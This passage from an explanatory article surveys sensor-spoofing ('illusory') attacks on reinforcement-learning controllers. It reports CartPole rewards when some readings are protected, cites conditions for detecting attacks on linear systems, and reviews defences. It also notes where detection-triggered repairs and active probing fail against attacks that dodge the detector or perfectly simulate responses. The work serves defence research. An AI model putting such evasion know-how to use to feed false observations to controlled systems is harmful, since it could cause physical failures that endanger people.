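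In their earlier version, they also tested what they call reality feedback, meaning readings that the attacker can't alter. In CartPole, they protected either the two pole readings or the two cart readings and let the attacker alter the rest. The table shows the agent's reward out of 500.

| Protected readings | Ordinary agent | Agent trained under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pole | 9.8 | 182 |
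| Cart | 8.8 | 15.5 |

A trusted reading barely helped an agent that had not learned to rely on it. After training, the pole readings helped a great deal because they show which way the pole is falling, but the agent still lost nearly two-thirds of its reward. The final version omits this test but still recommends protecting the sensors and their connections.

Trusted readings can also be used to check the others, and the best ones for this purpose may be different. According to *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), a defender of a linear system can detect every attack on a given number of sensors only if the remaining sensors always determine the system's full state. CartPole is almost linear near the upright position. A falling pole pulls slightly on the cart, so trusted cart readings would eventually reveal the pole's true motion in an exact simulation. With noisy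 sensors, the pull may be too weak to give a quick warning. The pole moves in the same way wherever the cart is, so a defender who trusts only the pole readings could miss a false cart position that hides the cart rolling off the track.

Sun and colleagues note that a single true image can expose an invented sequence if the agent sees it before the harm is done. A car could compare its camera images with readings from a separate distance sensor before entering a crossing. This check works less well against the attack that stays close to the real scene, unless the second sensor also detects pedestrians.

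Some defences act only once an attack is suspected. *MDRC* (2026) reconstructs usable readings for traffic lights after a separate detector reports a problem, so an attack that avoids the detector also avoids the repair. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) continuously estimates which sensors are under attack and chooses actions that help identify them. These actions would expose a replayed recording, but a perfect illusory attack would simulate the correct response to them, so they can expose it only if at least one relevant sensor is outside the attacker's control.

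Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no independent measure of its performance. A human operator often has one and can see that the real pole has fallen, but only after the failure. Starting each run from a position that someone has physically checked would provide an earlier safeguard. The attacker then couldn't begin with a mirror image and would have to introduce the false motion gradually, within the machine's ordinary noise.
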